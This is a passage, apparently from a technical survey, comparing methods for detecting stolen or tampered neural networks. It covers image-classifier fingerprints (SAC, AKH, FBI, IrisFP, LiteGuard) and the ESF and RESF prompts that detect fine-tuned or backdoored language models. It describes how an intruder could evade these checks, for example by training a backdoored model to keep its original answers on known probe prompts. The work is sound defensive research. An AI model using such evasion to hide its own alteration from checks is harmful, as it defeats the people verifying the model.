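The copies may have given the test images fewer different labels. Suppose the source model sorts 100 images into ten groups of ten. An unrelated model also makes ten groups of ten, but each contains one image from each of the source model's groups, so no two images share a group in both models. The two models' correlation matrices then differ in 18% of their entries.

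Suppose a copy keeps all of the source model's groups together, as SAC assumes it will, but merges them under three of its new labels. Its groups contain 40, 30 and 30 images, and 34% of the entries in its matrix are ones, compared with 10% in the source model's. The two matrices differ in 24% of their entries, so the copy looks less like the source than the unrelated model does.

Probabilities would help here because two groups with the same top label can still have different second- and third-ranked labels, which keeps the cosine between their outputs below 1. This is consistent with the AUC of 1.0 that Guan and colleagues obtained with probabilities for the same kind of copy. They didn't report how many labels each model used, so the merging of groups is still a guess.

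The owner can't use a perfectly reversed ranking by accusing the models furthest from hers, because she doesn't know what the copier did. Reversing the test to catch fully retrained copies would miss every fine-tuned, pruned or extracted copy.

### Which parts of the method make a difference

To see what the mixed images contribute, Guan and colleagues ran SAC on 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images instead. The AUC stayed at 1.00 for fine-tuning, pruning and transfer to new classes, but it dropped from 1.00 to 0.88 for extraction from labels and from 0.92 to 0.78 for adversarial extraction. An owner who worries only about light changes to stolen weights could apparently skip the CutMix step, at least for networks like these.

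They also tried images that the source model gets wrong, without using surrogate models to select the mistakes that copies share. These images did no better than ordinary ones, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.75 for the same two attacks. But they again started from only 100 images, and a model with 87.3% accuracy would misclassify about 13 of them. They attribute the result to this shortage of images, so it doesn't show whether SAC-w needs its surrogates.

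SAC needs few inputs. SAC-w recognised the various copies using 50 misclassified images, and SAC-m did so by mixing 50 or 100 ordinary images. Guan and colleagues later got high AUCs from SAC-JC with as few as 25 compressed images.

Cosine and Gaussian similarity both scored 1.0 on every kind of copy in 2022. The 2024 results were mixed. On face emotions, the Gaussian version was better at recognising adversarially extracted copies (0.98 against 0.93), while the cosine version was slightly better at recognising pruned copies and copies extracted from probabilities.

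### What a fingerprint costs to make

SAC-m needed 4.45 seconds to prepare a CIFAR-10 fingerprint. EWE took 277 seconds, IPGuard 456 and SAC-w 2,380. Conferrable examples took 25,537 seconds (about seven hours), 5,738 times as long as SAC-m. EWE also lowered the source model's accuracy from 87.3% to 83.3%, while the fingerprints left it unchanged.

Guan and colleagues claim a speed-up of 34,393 times for SAC-JC over conferrable examples. They report times of 0.16 seconds for SAC-JC and 25,537 seconds for conferrable examples, a ratio of about 160,000, so the claimed speed-up is either too low or based on another measurement.

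These times cover only the making of the fingerprint. The owner also needs unrelated models to set a threshold, and training even one takes far longer than 4.45 seconds. She may already have some or be able to download them, but if she has to train several, SAC-m's advantage over a seven-hour method shrinks a great deal. Either way, she does this work only once for each source model, and seven hours may not be much to the owner of a network that took weeks to train.

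### Tests on face recognition

In the 2024 paper, Guan and colleagues tested SAC-JC on recognising emotions in the KDEF photographs of faces and on face verification. The verification test was closer to a real theft because the owner and the copier used separate collections, MS1MV2 and CASIA-WebFace, instead of halves of the same one.

A verification service returns no class labels, so Guan and colleagues tested distillation instead of extraction, assuming that the copier has the source model's weights. They also applied adversarial training directly to the source model.

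They added two measures to the AUC. The p-value comes from a t-test and is the probability of seeing a difference this large between the average scores of copies and unrelated models if the true averages were equal. The F1 score applies to one particular threshold and combines precision, the share of flagged models that are copies, with recall, the share of copies that the owner flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

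The results for SAC-JC were as follows.

| Task | Modification | AUC | p-value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fine-tuning, all layers | 0.99 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| Verification | Fine-tuning, last layer | 1.00 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| Verification | Pruning | 1.00 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 |
| Verification | Distillation | 0.92 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 |
| Verification | Adversarial training | 1.00 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 |
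| Emotion | Fine-tuning, all layers | 1.00 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.95 |
| Emotion | Fine-tuning, last layer | 1.00 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.95 |
| Emotion | Pruning | 0.99 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.95 |
| Emotion | Extraction from labels | 0.92 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.84 |
| Emotion | Extraction from probabilities | 0.97 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.90 |
| Emotion | Adversarial extraction | 0.93 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.88 |

Distillation was SAC-JC's weak point in verification. Conferrable examples, which Guan and colleagues had to adapt to the task, did better, with an AUC of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.93. On the emotion task, SAC-JC clearly led for every kind of extraction. IPGuard scored 0.61 for extraction from labels and 0.36 for adversarial extraction, and conferrable examples scored 0.77 and 0.58 respectively.

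In the pruning test on emotions, Guan and colleagues pruned at most 25%, less than on CIFAR-10, but this did more damage, lowering accuracy from 86.2% to 69.2%. The same pruning ratio can evidently do very different amounts of damage, so the 60% limit from CIFAR-10 should not be applied to other networks.

The p-values are a poor guide to how well a method detects copies. In verification, SAC-JC has a smaller p-value for distillation than for pruning, although it recognised every pruned copy and confused some of the distilled ones with unrelated models. A p-value depends on how many models the researchers trained as well as on how far apart the scores are, but not on which group scored higher. Conferrable examples had a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for adversarial training in verification, but an AUC of 0.00, because the copies scored lower than the unrelated models.

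F1 is more useful than the AUC because it reflects errors that the AUC misses. For fine-tuned emotion classifiers, SAC-JC's AUC of 1.00 means that every copy was closer to the source than any unrelated model, so a perfect threshold existed. Guan and colleagues set their threshold at the smallest distance among only four unrelated models. This caught every copy, so the F1 of 0.95 must come from false accusations. With 20 copies, it corresponds to two unrelated models flagged. IPGuard and conferrable examples also had an AUC of 1.00 here, and their F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.83 correspond to six and eight false accusations. SAC-JC made the fewest of the three, but even two among 20 unrelated models would worry an owner who intends to sue.

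The table's AUC and F1 for full fine-tuning in verification are inconsistent. An AUC of 0.99 means that at least one unrelated model was closer to the source than some copy. Any threshold must then miss a copy or flag an unrelated model, and with about 20 copies a single error lowers F1 to 0.98 or less. Guan and colleagues may have calculated the two measures on different sets of models.

Compression made the largest difference where a copier had trained a new network. SAC's score for distillation in verification was 0.56 with clean photographs and 0.92 with compressed ones, and its score for adversarial extraction on emotions was 0.70 with clean photographs and 0.93 with compressed ones. Guan and colleagues also tried using no correlation matrix and just counting how often a suspect repeated the source model's mistakes on compressed photographs. In verification, this gave an AUC of 0.00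 for full fine-tuning and 0.02 for adversarial training. The source model's mistakes in this task are all wrong "no" answers, and further training may have corrected them.

SAC-JC remained effective when the emotion classifier's architecture changed. Its average AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for each of the four architectures, and the lowest single score was 0.90, for adversarial extraction from a DenseNet.

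### How the choice of tests affects the comparison

Guan and colleagues, who developed SAC, showed that it works under stated conditions on several datasets and source architectures. The gap for adversarial extraction is too large and consistent to be an accident of one training run. Their results are weaker evidence of how much better SAC is than competing methods, because they also had to run those methods themselves.

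The scores for the older methods vary a lot between papers. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* reports an AUC of 1.0 for its own method, conferrable examples, on retrained CIFAR-10 networks and 0.63 for IPGuard. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, conferrable examples scored between 0.83 and 0.90 for ordinary extraction, and IPGuard scored 0.81. One paper used a small ResNet as the source model and the other used a VGG, and they tested different mixes of copies. Both papers rank conferrable examples at or above IPGuard for ordinary extraction, and both report a perfect score for the newest method they tested.

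Guan and colleagues were right to include adversarial training from scratch, a known weakness of earlier methods. The paper that introduced conferrable examples also introduced this attack, which it adapted to fingerprints of that kind, and reported that it defeats them. But Guan and colleagues did not include an attack adapted to SAC. A copier who knew the method could, for example, add a term to the training loss that rewards a correlation matrix unlike the source model's, and these tests do not show how much accuracy the copy would lose as a result.

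These experiments depend on the choice of unrelated models as well as copies. Godinot and colleagues found the 2022 benchmark "especially well suited" to SAC because its copies and unrelated models are easy to tell apart by their outputs on misclassified images. In tests for *FIT-Print* (2025), a rival fingerprint, SAC detected every fine-tuned, pruned and extracted copy but none of the transferred ones, and it flagged 39.6% of 144 independent models as stolen.

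## Independent comparisons with simpler methods

A stolen copy tends to repeat the source model's mistakes, so an owner could skip the correlation matrix and count how many mistakes a suspect model shares with hers. Godinot and colleagues compared this method with SAC and three other published fingerprints on the same sets of models, and it did about as well as the best of them.

### Three choices behind every fingerprint

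To compare methods that look very different, Godinot and colleagues describe each one by three choices the owner makes: which inputs to send, what to record about the answers, and how to decide whether two records match.

The model's owner can use ordinary images as inputs, or images that her model misclassifies, adversarial examples, or many variations of one image. She can record the answers as they are, compare them in fixed pairs as ModelDiff does, or compare every answer with every other as SAC does. To decide whether a suspect model is a copy, she either computes a distance between the two models' records or trains a classifier to judge them.

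An owner can combine the inputs of one method with the record of another. Godinot and colleagues produced about 100 new fingerprints this way from IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME (which queries many altered versions of each image). Many were worse than the originals. One of the better changes was to IPGuard's starting images. IPGuard normally builds its adversarial examples from ordinary images, and starting from images that the source model already misclassifies raised its TPR at 5% FPR by 10 percentage points on one benchmark. This suggests that some of SAC's success comes from its misclassified images rather than its matrix.

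### Counting shared mistakes

Godinot and colleagues call their baseline the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after Tolstoy's remark that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner picks a random image that her model misclassifies and sends it to the suspect model. If the suspect model returns the same wrong label, she flags it as a copy.

An exact copy always returns the same label, so the test never misses one. For other models, Godinot and colleagues prove a limit on false accusations. Let e be the source model's error rate, e′ the suspect's error rate, and δ the share of all inputs that the two models label differently. If they differ on an input that the source model gets right, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most a share e′ of inputs. The other disagreements, at least δ − e′ of all inputs, must fall on the source model's mistakes. Those mistakes make up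 a share e of all inputs, so

P(one query clears the suspect) ≥ (δ − e′) / e

Suppose both models are 87% accurate and differ on 18% of inputs. The probability that one misclassified image clears the unrelated model is then at least 0.05/0.13, or about 0.385, compared with 0.18 for a random image.

The owner can send ten such images and accuse the suspect only if all ten labels match. This rule clears the unrelated model at least 99.2% of the time, compared with 86% for ten random images. However, it also clears a fine-tuned copy that changes even one of the ten labels. If fine-tuning preserves 95% of the source model's mistakes, the owner misses the copy 40% of the time.

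Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several queries, which tolerates a few changed answers. In the example, their bound is too weak to justify this, because it allows an unrelated model to match up to 61.5% of the source model's mistakes. A majority vote would usually flag a model that matched 61.5%, and adding queries would make this false accusation more likely.

A tighter bound, which is not in their paper, solves this problem. Let b be the share of inputs that only the suspect gets wrong. The share that only the source model gets wrong is then b + e − e′. The models disagree on all of these inputs, so the two shares add up to at most δ, and b is at most (δ − e + e′)/2. The remaining disagreements fall on the source model's mistakes, which gives

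P(one query clears the suspect) ≥ (δ + e − e′) / 2e

In the example this is 0.69, so an unrelated model matches at most 31% of the mistakes. With 100 queries, a majority vote would flag the unrelated model less than once in 10,000 tries and would almost certainly catch the copy that kept 95% of the mistakes.

Both bounds depend on δ. If an unrelated model trained on similar data differed from the source on only 8% of inputs, the original bound would be negative and the tighter one would be 0.31. The owner therefore has a guarantee only against models that differ enough from hers. Neither bound gives the share of mistakes that a modified copy keeps, which she has to measure by experiment.

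The model's owner also needs enough misclassified images to send to the suspect model. To find 100 of them, she has to label about 770 images if her model is 87% accurate, and 10,000 if it is 99% accurate.

### Results with 100 queries

Godinot and colleagues used two existing benchmarks. SACBench consists of the CIFAR-10 models that Guan and colleagues released with SAC. ModelReuse comes from Li and colleagues, who developed ModelDiff, and contains classifiers for flowers and dog breeds. The table shows the TPR at 5% FPR with 100 queries, averaged over five runs.

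| Copy | SAC | AKH | IPGuard | ModelDiff | ZestOfLIME | Random ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quantized | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Transferred | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Pruned | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Extracted from probabilities | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
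| Extracted from labels | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Adversarially extracted | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Random ordinary images were enough to detect every fine-tuned copy, so a perfect score on that task is not evidence that a more elaborate method is better. The methods' results differ when the copier trains a new network on the source model's outputs, and on those tasks SAC and AKH clearly outperform the methods that use adversarial examples.

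The difference between SAC and AKH roughly shows how much the correlation matrix adds. It is 0.01 for pruning, 0.03 for extraction from probabilities and 0.13 for extraction from labels. Only the difference for label extraction is large compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.02 or less for both methods. An owner who expects label extraction therefore has a reason to compute the matrix, but counting mistakes could be enough if the concern is pruning.

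These tests apparently don't include copies with new classes, where SAC may have a further advantage. AKH and IPGuard check for matching labels, so their perfect scores on transferred copies suggest that those copies kept the original classes. Counting mistakes can also fail on other tasks, as Guan and colleagues found in face verification.

### Why SAC scored 0.59 after an AUC of 1.00

Guan and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for SAC on CIFAR-10 copies extracted from labels. The change of metric can't explain the drop to 0.59, because an AUC of exactly 1 means some threshold catches every copy without flagging any unrelated model.

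The choice of models probably explains this. The 0.59 figure combines SACBench with the flower and dog classifiers from ModelReuse. If SAC caught every label-extracted copy on SACBench and the three datasets counted equally, its average on the other two would be about 0.4. The adversarially extracted copies come only from SACBench, and SAC caught all of them. This difference in models also explains why the supposedly harder attack looks easier in the table.

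Godinot and colleagues list SACBench as the only source of the fine-tuned and transfer copies too, so the perfect scores on them don't show that SAC would recognise such copies in another collection.

### Why the benchmark is easy

For every pair of models, Godinot and colleagues measured the share of the source model's mistakes that the other model labelled differently. On SACBench, this share was low for copies and high for unrelated models, with little variation within each group. On ModelReuse, the two groups overlapped considerably for both flowers and dogs.

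The clear separation on SACBench helps any method that starts from misclassified images. Godinot and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's models are not diverse enough. For example, the 20 unrelated models in the 2022 tests had only four architectures, so they cover less of the range of possible competitors than 20 different designs would.

Li and colleagues built the ModelReuse benchmark to test their own method, ModelDiff, but ModelDiff did not beat the AKH baseline on it. AKH matched the best of the published fingerprints on the dog classifiers and beat all of them on the flower classifiers.

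### How many queries to send

In the tests by Godinot and colleagues, most methods improved with more queries up to about 100 on SACBench and 50 on ModelReuse, then levelled off. SAC and ModelDiff, which both compare a model's answers with one another, got worse between 100 and 400 queries.

One possible cause is that the later inputs were easier. Suppose an owner has 100 hard-to-classify images and adds 300 easy ones. Only one sixteenth of the new matrix compares two hard images. Most of the rest depends on whether the suspect classifies easy images correctly, so an accurate unrelated model can look closer to the source than a less accurate copy does. This is a guess, but an owner could check it by comparing the distances of known copies and unrelated models before choosing how many images to use.

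Sending fewer queries also makes the test harder to notice and less likely to disrupt the service. ZestOfLIME needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries to reach its published accuracy, far more than the 100 used in these comparisons.

### Ordinary images on which models disagree

Maho and colleagues also avoided adversarial examples but didn't restrict themselves to mistakes. They modified 35 public ImageNet classifiers to produce a set of 1,081 models, including the originals. Several of the 35 had the same architecture and differed only in their training. Maho and colleagues counted these as unrelated, which makes the test harder.

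Their method, FBI, records only whether each answer is right or wrong. (If an image has no true label, the majority answer of the known models replaces it.) The owner then measures how well the source model's record Y predicts the suspect's record Z:

D = 1 − I(Z, Y) / min(H(Z), H(Y))

H is the entropy of a record, which measures its uncertainty in bits. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one record reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose the source model gets 50 of 100 images right. If a copy matches it on 90 images, 45 right and 45 wrong, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and D is 0.47. If an unrelated model gets right 25 of the images the source model got right and 25 of those it got wrong, the source model's record gives no information about the unrelated model's, and D is 1.

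The choice of images mattered a great deal with 100 queries and much less with 200.

| Inputs | TPR at 5% FPR, 100 queries | TPR at 5% FPR, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary images | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% correctly classified, 70% misclassified | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Highest entropy | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| IPGuard's adversarial examples | 66.9% | 72.7% |

In the third row, the owner runs many known models on her images and keeps the images whose labels vary most, as measured by entropy. The entropy is zero if every model gives an image the same label, and 2 bits if the labels are split evenly among four classes. An owner without a collection of models can use the mixture in the second row and send 200 images instead.

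An owner can't use only misclassified images with this method. When Maho and colleagues tried it, the TPR fell to 0.1% with 100 queries. The source model's record is then "wrong" for every image, so it has zero entropy and can't be used to predict anything. When 5% of the images were correctly classified ones, the TPR rose to 84.8%. AKH works with misclassified images alone because it records which wrong label the model gave. An owner therefore has to consider what the method records when choosing images.

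The hardest modification for FBI was randomized smoothing, in which the service combines its predictions for 100 noisy versions of each image. With high-entropy images and 100 queries, FBI detected 85.6% of these copies. It detected 93.7% of copies pruned across all layers and 94.1% of fully fine-tuned copies. For every other modification, it detected at least 97% of copies.

Maho and colleagues found that IPGuard detected only 0.5% of fully fine-tuned copies, whereas Godinot and colleagues found that it detected every fine-tuned copy on SACBench. The two studies used different datasets, architectures and training, and Maho and colleagues used a faster attack to generate IPGuard's inputs. Still, the difference in results shows that "robust to fine-tuning" means little without a description of the fine-tuning.

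FBI's figures are not comparable with SAC's score on extracted copies, because Maho and colleagues left out extraction altogether.

### A separate test of sensitive samples

Maho and colleagues also tested sensitive samples on their original task, tampering detection. They used He and colleagues' released code to generate 20 inputs for each ImageNet classifier, and allowed two levels of distortion. The table gives the share of modified models that passed as the original.

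| Modification | Missed with smaller distortion (8/255) | Missed with larger distortion (16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 20.3% | 1.8% |
| Pruning, all layers | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| Pruning, last layer | 31.5% | 21.4% |
| Pruning, whole filters | 57.4% | 48.5% |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 100% | 97.1% |
| JPEG compression of incoming images | 100% | 97.1% |

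These rates are much worse than those from 2019, when eight inputs detected nearly every alteration to smaller networks. Rounding weights to 16 bits changes them very little, so it is understandable that 20 inputs missed it. The JPEG result is stranger, because compression changes the pixels and should often move an input across a nearby decision boundary. This suggests that many of the inputs were not close to a boundary. One possible reason is that the released code maximises a sum of log-probabilities, which can favour confident predictions.

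Using two ordinary images, FBI detected every modification except pruning of the last layer, which it missed 16.9% of the time. The comparison favors FBI, though, because its owner already had all the modified models and picked images that she knew would distinguish them from the original, whereas sensitive samples require no knowledge of the modification. Ordinary images can work very well if a customer can list the likely changes in advance, but this test doesn't show how well they detect changes she didn't expect.

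### Larger sets of copies and unrelated models

AKH has since done worse in tests with more models. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 queries and, for each source model, 120 copies and 120 unrelated models from six architectures. AKH's AUC ranged from 0.710, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, to 0.867, for a MobileNet on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 copies that had undergone adversarial training, the AUC was 0.531 on CIFAR-10 and 0.221 on CIFAR-100, so unrelated models there usually shared more answers with the source than the copies did.

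Geng and colleagues describe AKH as adversarial examples that start from misclassified images, which is not the method that Godinot and colleagues proposed. Yang and colleagues, who describe it correctly, obtained a similar AUC of 0.723 on CIFAR-10. Both teams tested the baseline against their own new methods, but their results are consistent with the warning that SACBench is too easy.

Neither team tested SAC. It might also do worse on these models, because it scored close to AKH on most of the earlier tasks, but it did better than AKH on label extraction, so their results can differ. In the test for *FIT-Print*, SAC flagged 39.6% of independent models, which is more direct evidence that its original results don't hold for every collection of models.

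IrisFP adapts an idea from tampering detection, which is to use inputs near the point where many classes meet. An exact tie between classes would be too fragile for copy detection, so the owner makes one class more likely and keeps the others equal. With ten classes, she might aim for a probability of 0.40 for one class and 0.067 for each of the rest. She then makes slightly altered versions of each input, each with a different most likely class, and keeps the groups of inputs and altered versions that best separate nine known copies from nine unrelated models. IrisFP had an AUC of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but only 0.545, close to chance, for adversarially trained copies on Tiny-ImageNet.

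Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGuard*, trained the inputs together with small classifiers. For each input, a classifier multiplies the suspect model's outputs by learned weights and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The owner averages the scores over 100 inputs. Such training normally requires many copies and unrelated models, but LiteGuard needs only the source model and one unrelated model because it also uses snapshots saved during their training. It doesn't depend on class labels, so it also works on networks that predict numbers or generate data.

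On CIFAR-100, with 91 copies and 100 unrelated models, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.945) and IPGuard had 0.708 (0.640 to 0.776). LiteGuard's AUC was again lowest for distilled copies, at 0.786, compared with 0.816 for a method based on adversarial trajectories. This comparison did not include SAC or sensitive samples.

IPGuard's interval for fine-tuned copies contains LiteGuard's entire interval of 0.994 to 0.998, which contradicts the paper's claim that LiteGuard's intervals never overlap with those of other methods. IPGuard's interval also extends to 1.004, although an AUC can't exceed 1. The intervals come from five runs on the same kinds of test models, so they don't show how much the AUC would change if a competitor used an architecture or training set that the tests left out.

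## Sensitivity and similarity fingerprints for language models

Given a text, a language model assigns every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The service picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each step is classification with about a hundred thousand classes, but the methods for image classifiers do not carry over directly.

One obstacle is that text is discrete. In a search for a sensitive image, gradient ascent can raise a pixel from 120 to 121, but it can't change a token such as "rust" by a small amount. The owner can instead apply gradient ascent to the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network, but she then has to find real tokens that keep most of the effect.

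Language model services also usually draw each token at random, with settings that control the draw. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, top-k sampling allows only the k most likely, and nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. An unaltered model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. A single changed label was proof of tampering with an image classifier, but treating a single changed answer from a language model as proof would raise false alarms.

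Copy detection is also difficult because many language models openly descend from a few base models. Two descendants of the same base can resemble each other even though neither derives from the other. For *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected at least seven public derivatives of each of seven base models.

### Prompts that enlarge the last hidden activation

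Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, start from the sensitivity used for image classifiers, the length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Maximising it over billions of weights would need second derivatives of an enormous function, so they simplify it. They consider only the last layer, which multiplies the last hidden activation h by a weight matrix to produce d logits. The length of that layer's gradient is

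‖∂z/∂W‖ = √d × ‖h‖

where z stands for the logits. Since d is fixed, ESF looks for the prompt x that maximises ‖h(x)‖, which takes only first derivatives. The probabilities have dropped out of the objective, as they do for an image classifier when the owner measures raw logits, so ESF does not deliberately look for prompts on which two tokens nearly tie.

Bai and colleagues justify using one layer with a proof that the sensitivities of any two layers stay within constant factors of each other. The gap between those factors can grow exponentially with depth, so the proof guarantees little for a deep network. Their experiments are more convincing. Prompts optimised with the gradient of all layers detected a backdoor in the last three layers between 2 and 15 percentage points more often than ESF's prompts did, but the difference almost disappeared with five prompts. For LLaMA-3-8B, using one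 layer cut the time per prompt from 1,017 seconds to 299.

A second proof, meant to show that high sensitivity guarantees a visible change in the output on average, wrongly treats the length of the gradient as a lower limit on the change in the logits. As with images, it is only an upper limit.

Bai and colleagues optimise 2,500 prompts for each model and keep the 500 most sensitive. They describe the gradient ascent but not how they convert its result back into tokens. To allow for sampling, they record the original model's 50 most likely tokens for the first position of each answer and treat any other token there as evidence of tampering. If the service samples from at most the 50 most likely tokens, an unaltered model cannot fail this test at any temperature.

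When the customer sends several prompts, ESF picks them to be as different as possible. It starts with a random prompt and repeatedly adds the one whose hidden activation is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. This serves the same purpose as the neuron-covering rule for images. In one test, a single prompt detected a backdoor 47.6% of the time. A random pair detected it 61.6% of the time, below the 72.5% expected if the two prompts were independent, so the prompts tended to miss the same altered models. A pair chosen for the distance between its activations reached 88.2%.

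### Prompts with a favoured but movable answer

RESF, by Hu and colleagues, uses the entropy H of the next token's probabilities. Its objective is

J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights and λ sets the balance. The first term rewards prompts on which a weight change alters the entropy. The second penalises prompts on which even the original model answers erratically.

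The first term comes from approximating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered probabilities. For a small weight change Δ, the divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly the log-probabilities respond to each pair of weights. Hu and colleagues do not know Δ, so they try to make the sum of F's diagonal entries large. They show that this sum is at least ‖∇H‖² / (log V)² for a vocabulary of V tokens, and maximise that lower bound instead.

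A two-token calculation, which is not in the RESF paper, shows what kind of prompt this favours. If the leading token has probability p and is ahead by z logits, the entropy changes with z at the rate z·p(1 − p), ignoring the sign. The rate is zero at an exact tie, where entropy peaks and a small shift in either direction hardly lowers it. It is largest when p is about 82%, and at 99% it is still a fifth of that maximum. RESF therefore tends to select prompts where one token leads clearly but not overwhelmingly, and to avoid the ties that boundary methods for image classifiers look for.

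Hu and colleagues start the search from 20 random tokens and optimise their embeddings for 500 steps, without requiring the embeddings to match real tokens. They then run 200 steps of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm to substitute real tokens while trying to preserve the sensitivity. The objective again requires second derivatives, and generating 100 prompts for a model with seven billion weights takes about eight hours on two graphics cards.

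RESF handles sampling noise by sending each prompt up to 100 times and applying two rules to the answers:

1. **The support rule** raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set appears too early. If such tokens have a total probability of 0.1% in the original model and the owner accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm, one of them within the first 11 answers counts as tampering.
2. **The shape rule** starts at the thirtieth answer. It checks whether any temperature could explain the observed frequencies, and raises an alarm if none fits.

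The shape rule works because temperature only raises each probability to the same power β and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%. With β = 2, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The order stays the same, so if a service keeps returning the second token most often, its temperature is not the reason. The owner estimates β from the answers and then uses a chi-squared test, which compares observed with expected counts. She repeats the test after every answer from the thirtieth to the hundredth, so RESF divides the permitted risk by 71.

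Hu and colleagues also claim that low entropy limits how often an unaltered model produces a token other than its most likely one, to at most H / log V, where H is the entropy and V is the vocabulary size. This bound is wrong, because if two tokens each have a probability of 50% in a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives 6% but the true figure is 50%. Their measured false-alarm rates are better evidence, and with one prompt these ranged from 0.24% to 1.52% across five models.

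### Detection rates for altered language models

Both teams tested two Qwen-2.5 models, two LLaMA-3 models and a Mistral model, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each for one pass over 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. For the backdoors, 10% of the examples contained a trigger. Some runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The teams also compressed the weights to 4 or 8 bits each.

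The single-prompt columns below are averages over the five models. The other two columns give the lowest rate for any model with five prompts.

| Alteration | ESF, one prompt | RESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts (lowest) | RESF, five prompts (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 92.6% | 80.8% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 69.7% | 65.2% | 100% | 99.99% |
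| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 67.1% | 42.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor, all layers | 93.2% | 82.9% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 71.3% | 67.5% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 74.1% | 42.0% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 70.4% | 75.8% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 55.2% | 60.0% | 99.2% | 97.0% |

ESF was better at detecting fine-tuning and backdoors with one prompt, and RESF was better at detecting compression. ESF also needs only one answer per prompt, so five prompts take five queries, compared with up to 500 for RESF. The extra queries let RESF detect a change in the proportions of familiar tokens, which ESF does not detect. The teams generated their altered models separately, so small differences in the table mean little.

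RESF's results with five prompts are hard to reconcile with its results with one. On Mistral, a single prompt detected LoRA fine-tuning 32% of the time. If one alarm among five independent prompts counted as a detection, the rate would be about 85%, but Hu and colleagues report 97.8%. The false-alarm rate on the same model fell from 0.24% to 0.01%, although more chances for an alarm should have raised it. A test that pooled all the answers might achieve both improvements, but they do not describe how they combine prompts.

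ESF has a similar problem when the service samples more widely than the owner allowed for. When the service sampled from the 100 most likely tokens, the unaltered model triggered an alarm 11.2% of the time with one prompt and 2.8% with five. Bai and colleagues state that an alarm on any one prompt counts. Under that rule, five prompts must trigger an alarm at least as often as any one of them alone, and five independent prompts with an 11.2% rate each would do so about 45% of the time.

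The sampling settings also affect detection. ESF's prompts exposed a backdoor in the last three layers of the smallest Qwen model 98.2% of the time when the service sampled from at most ten tokens, but only 47.8% when it sampled from up to 100. With the narrower setting, the altered model's most likely tokens were almost always outside the original's top 50, whereas the wider setting often let it pick a token inside the top 50. Low temperatures make detection harder for RESF because they hide changes among the less likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.1, five prompts still detected at least 84.7% of backdoors in that model. Raising the temperature from the recorded 0.7 to 1.0 increased RESF's false alarms to 2.1%.

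Neither team reports a test with a hidden system prompt, an instruction the service places before the user's text. Such an instruction changes the next token's probabilities even if the weights are intact, so a customer has to make sure the provider sends her prompts to the model unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also tried the 2019 sensitive samples and PublicCheck on the smallest Qwen model, treating the most likely token as the label. The 2019 method detected 12% to 15% of backdoors with one input, and RESF detected 42% to 89%. Ordinary prompts detected 14% to 24%, but they were used with RESF's repeated queries and statistical test, so the comparison does not show that the older inputs were worse than ordinary ones.

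An intruder who obtains the prompts can evade detection by them. When Bai and colleagues trained an altered model to keep its original answers to half of ESF's prompts, the detection rate for single prompts from that half fell to zero. The other half still worked well, so the owner needs to hold some prompts in reserve.

Like their image counterparts, these prompts cannot show that one model was derived from another. ESF's prompts for the smallest Qwen model raised an alarm in 95.2% of trials with a fully fine-tuned copy, but in 66.6% with the larger Qwen-2.5-7B. By this measure, the copy differs more from its source than a separate model from the same developer does.

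### Comparing activations on the same texts

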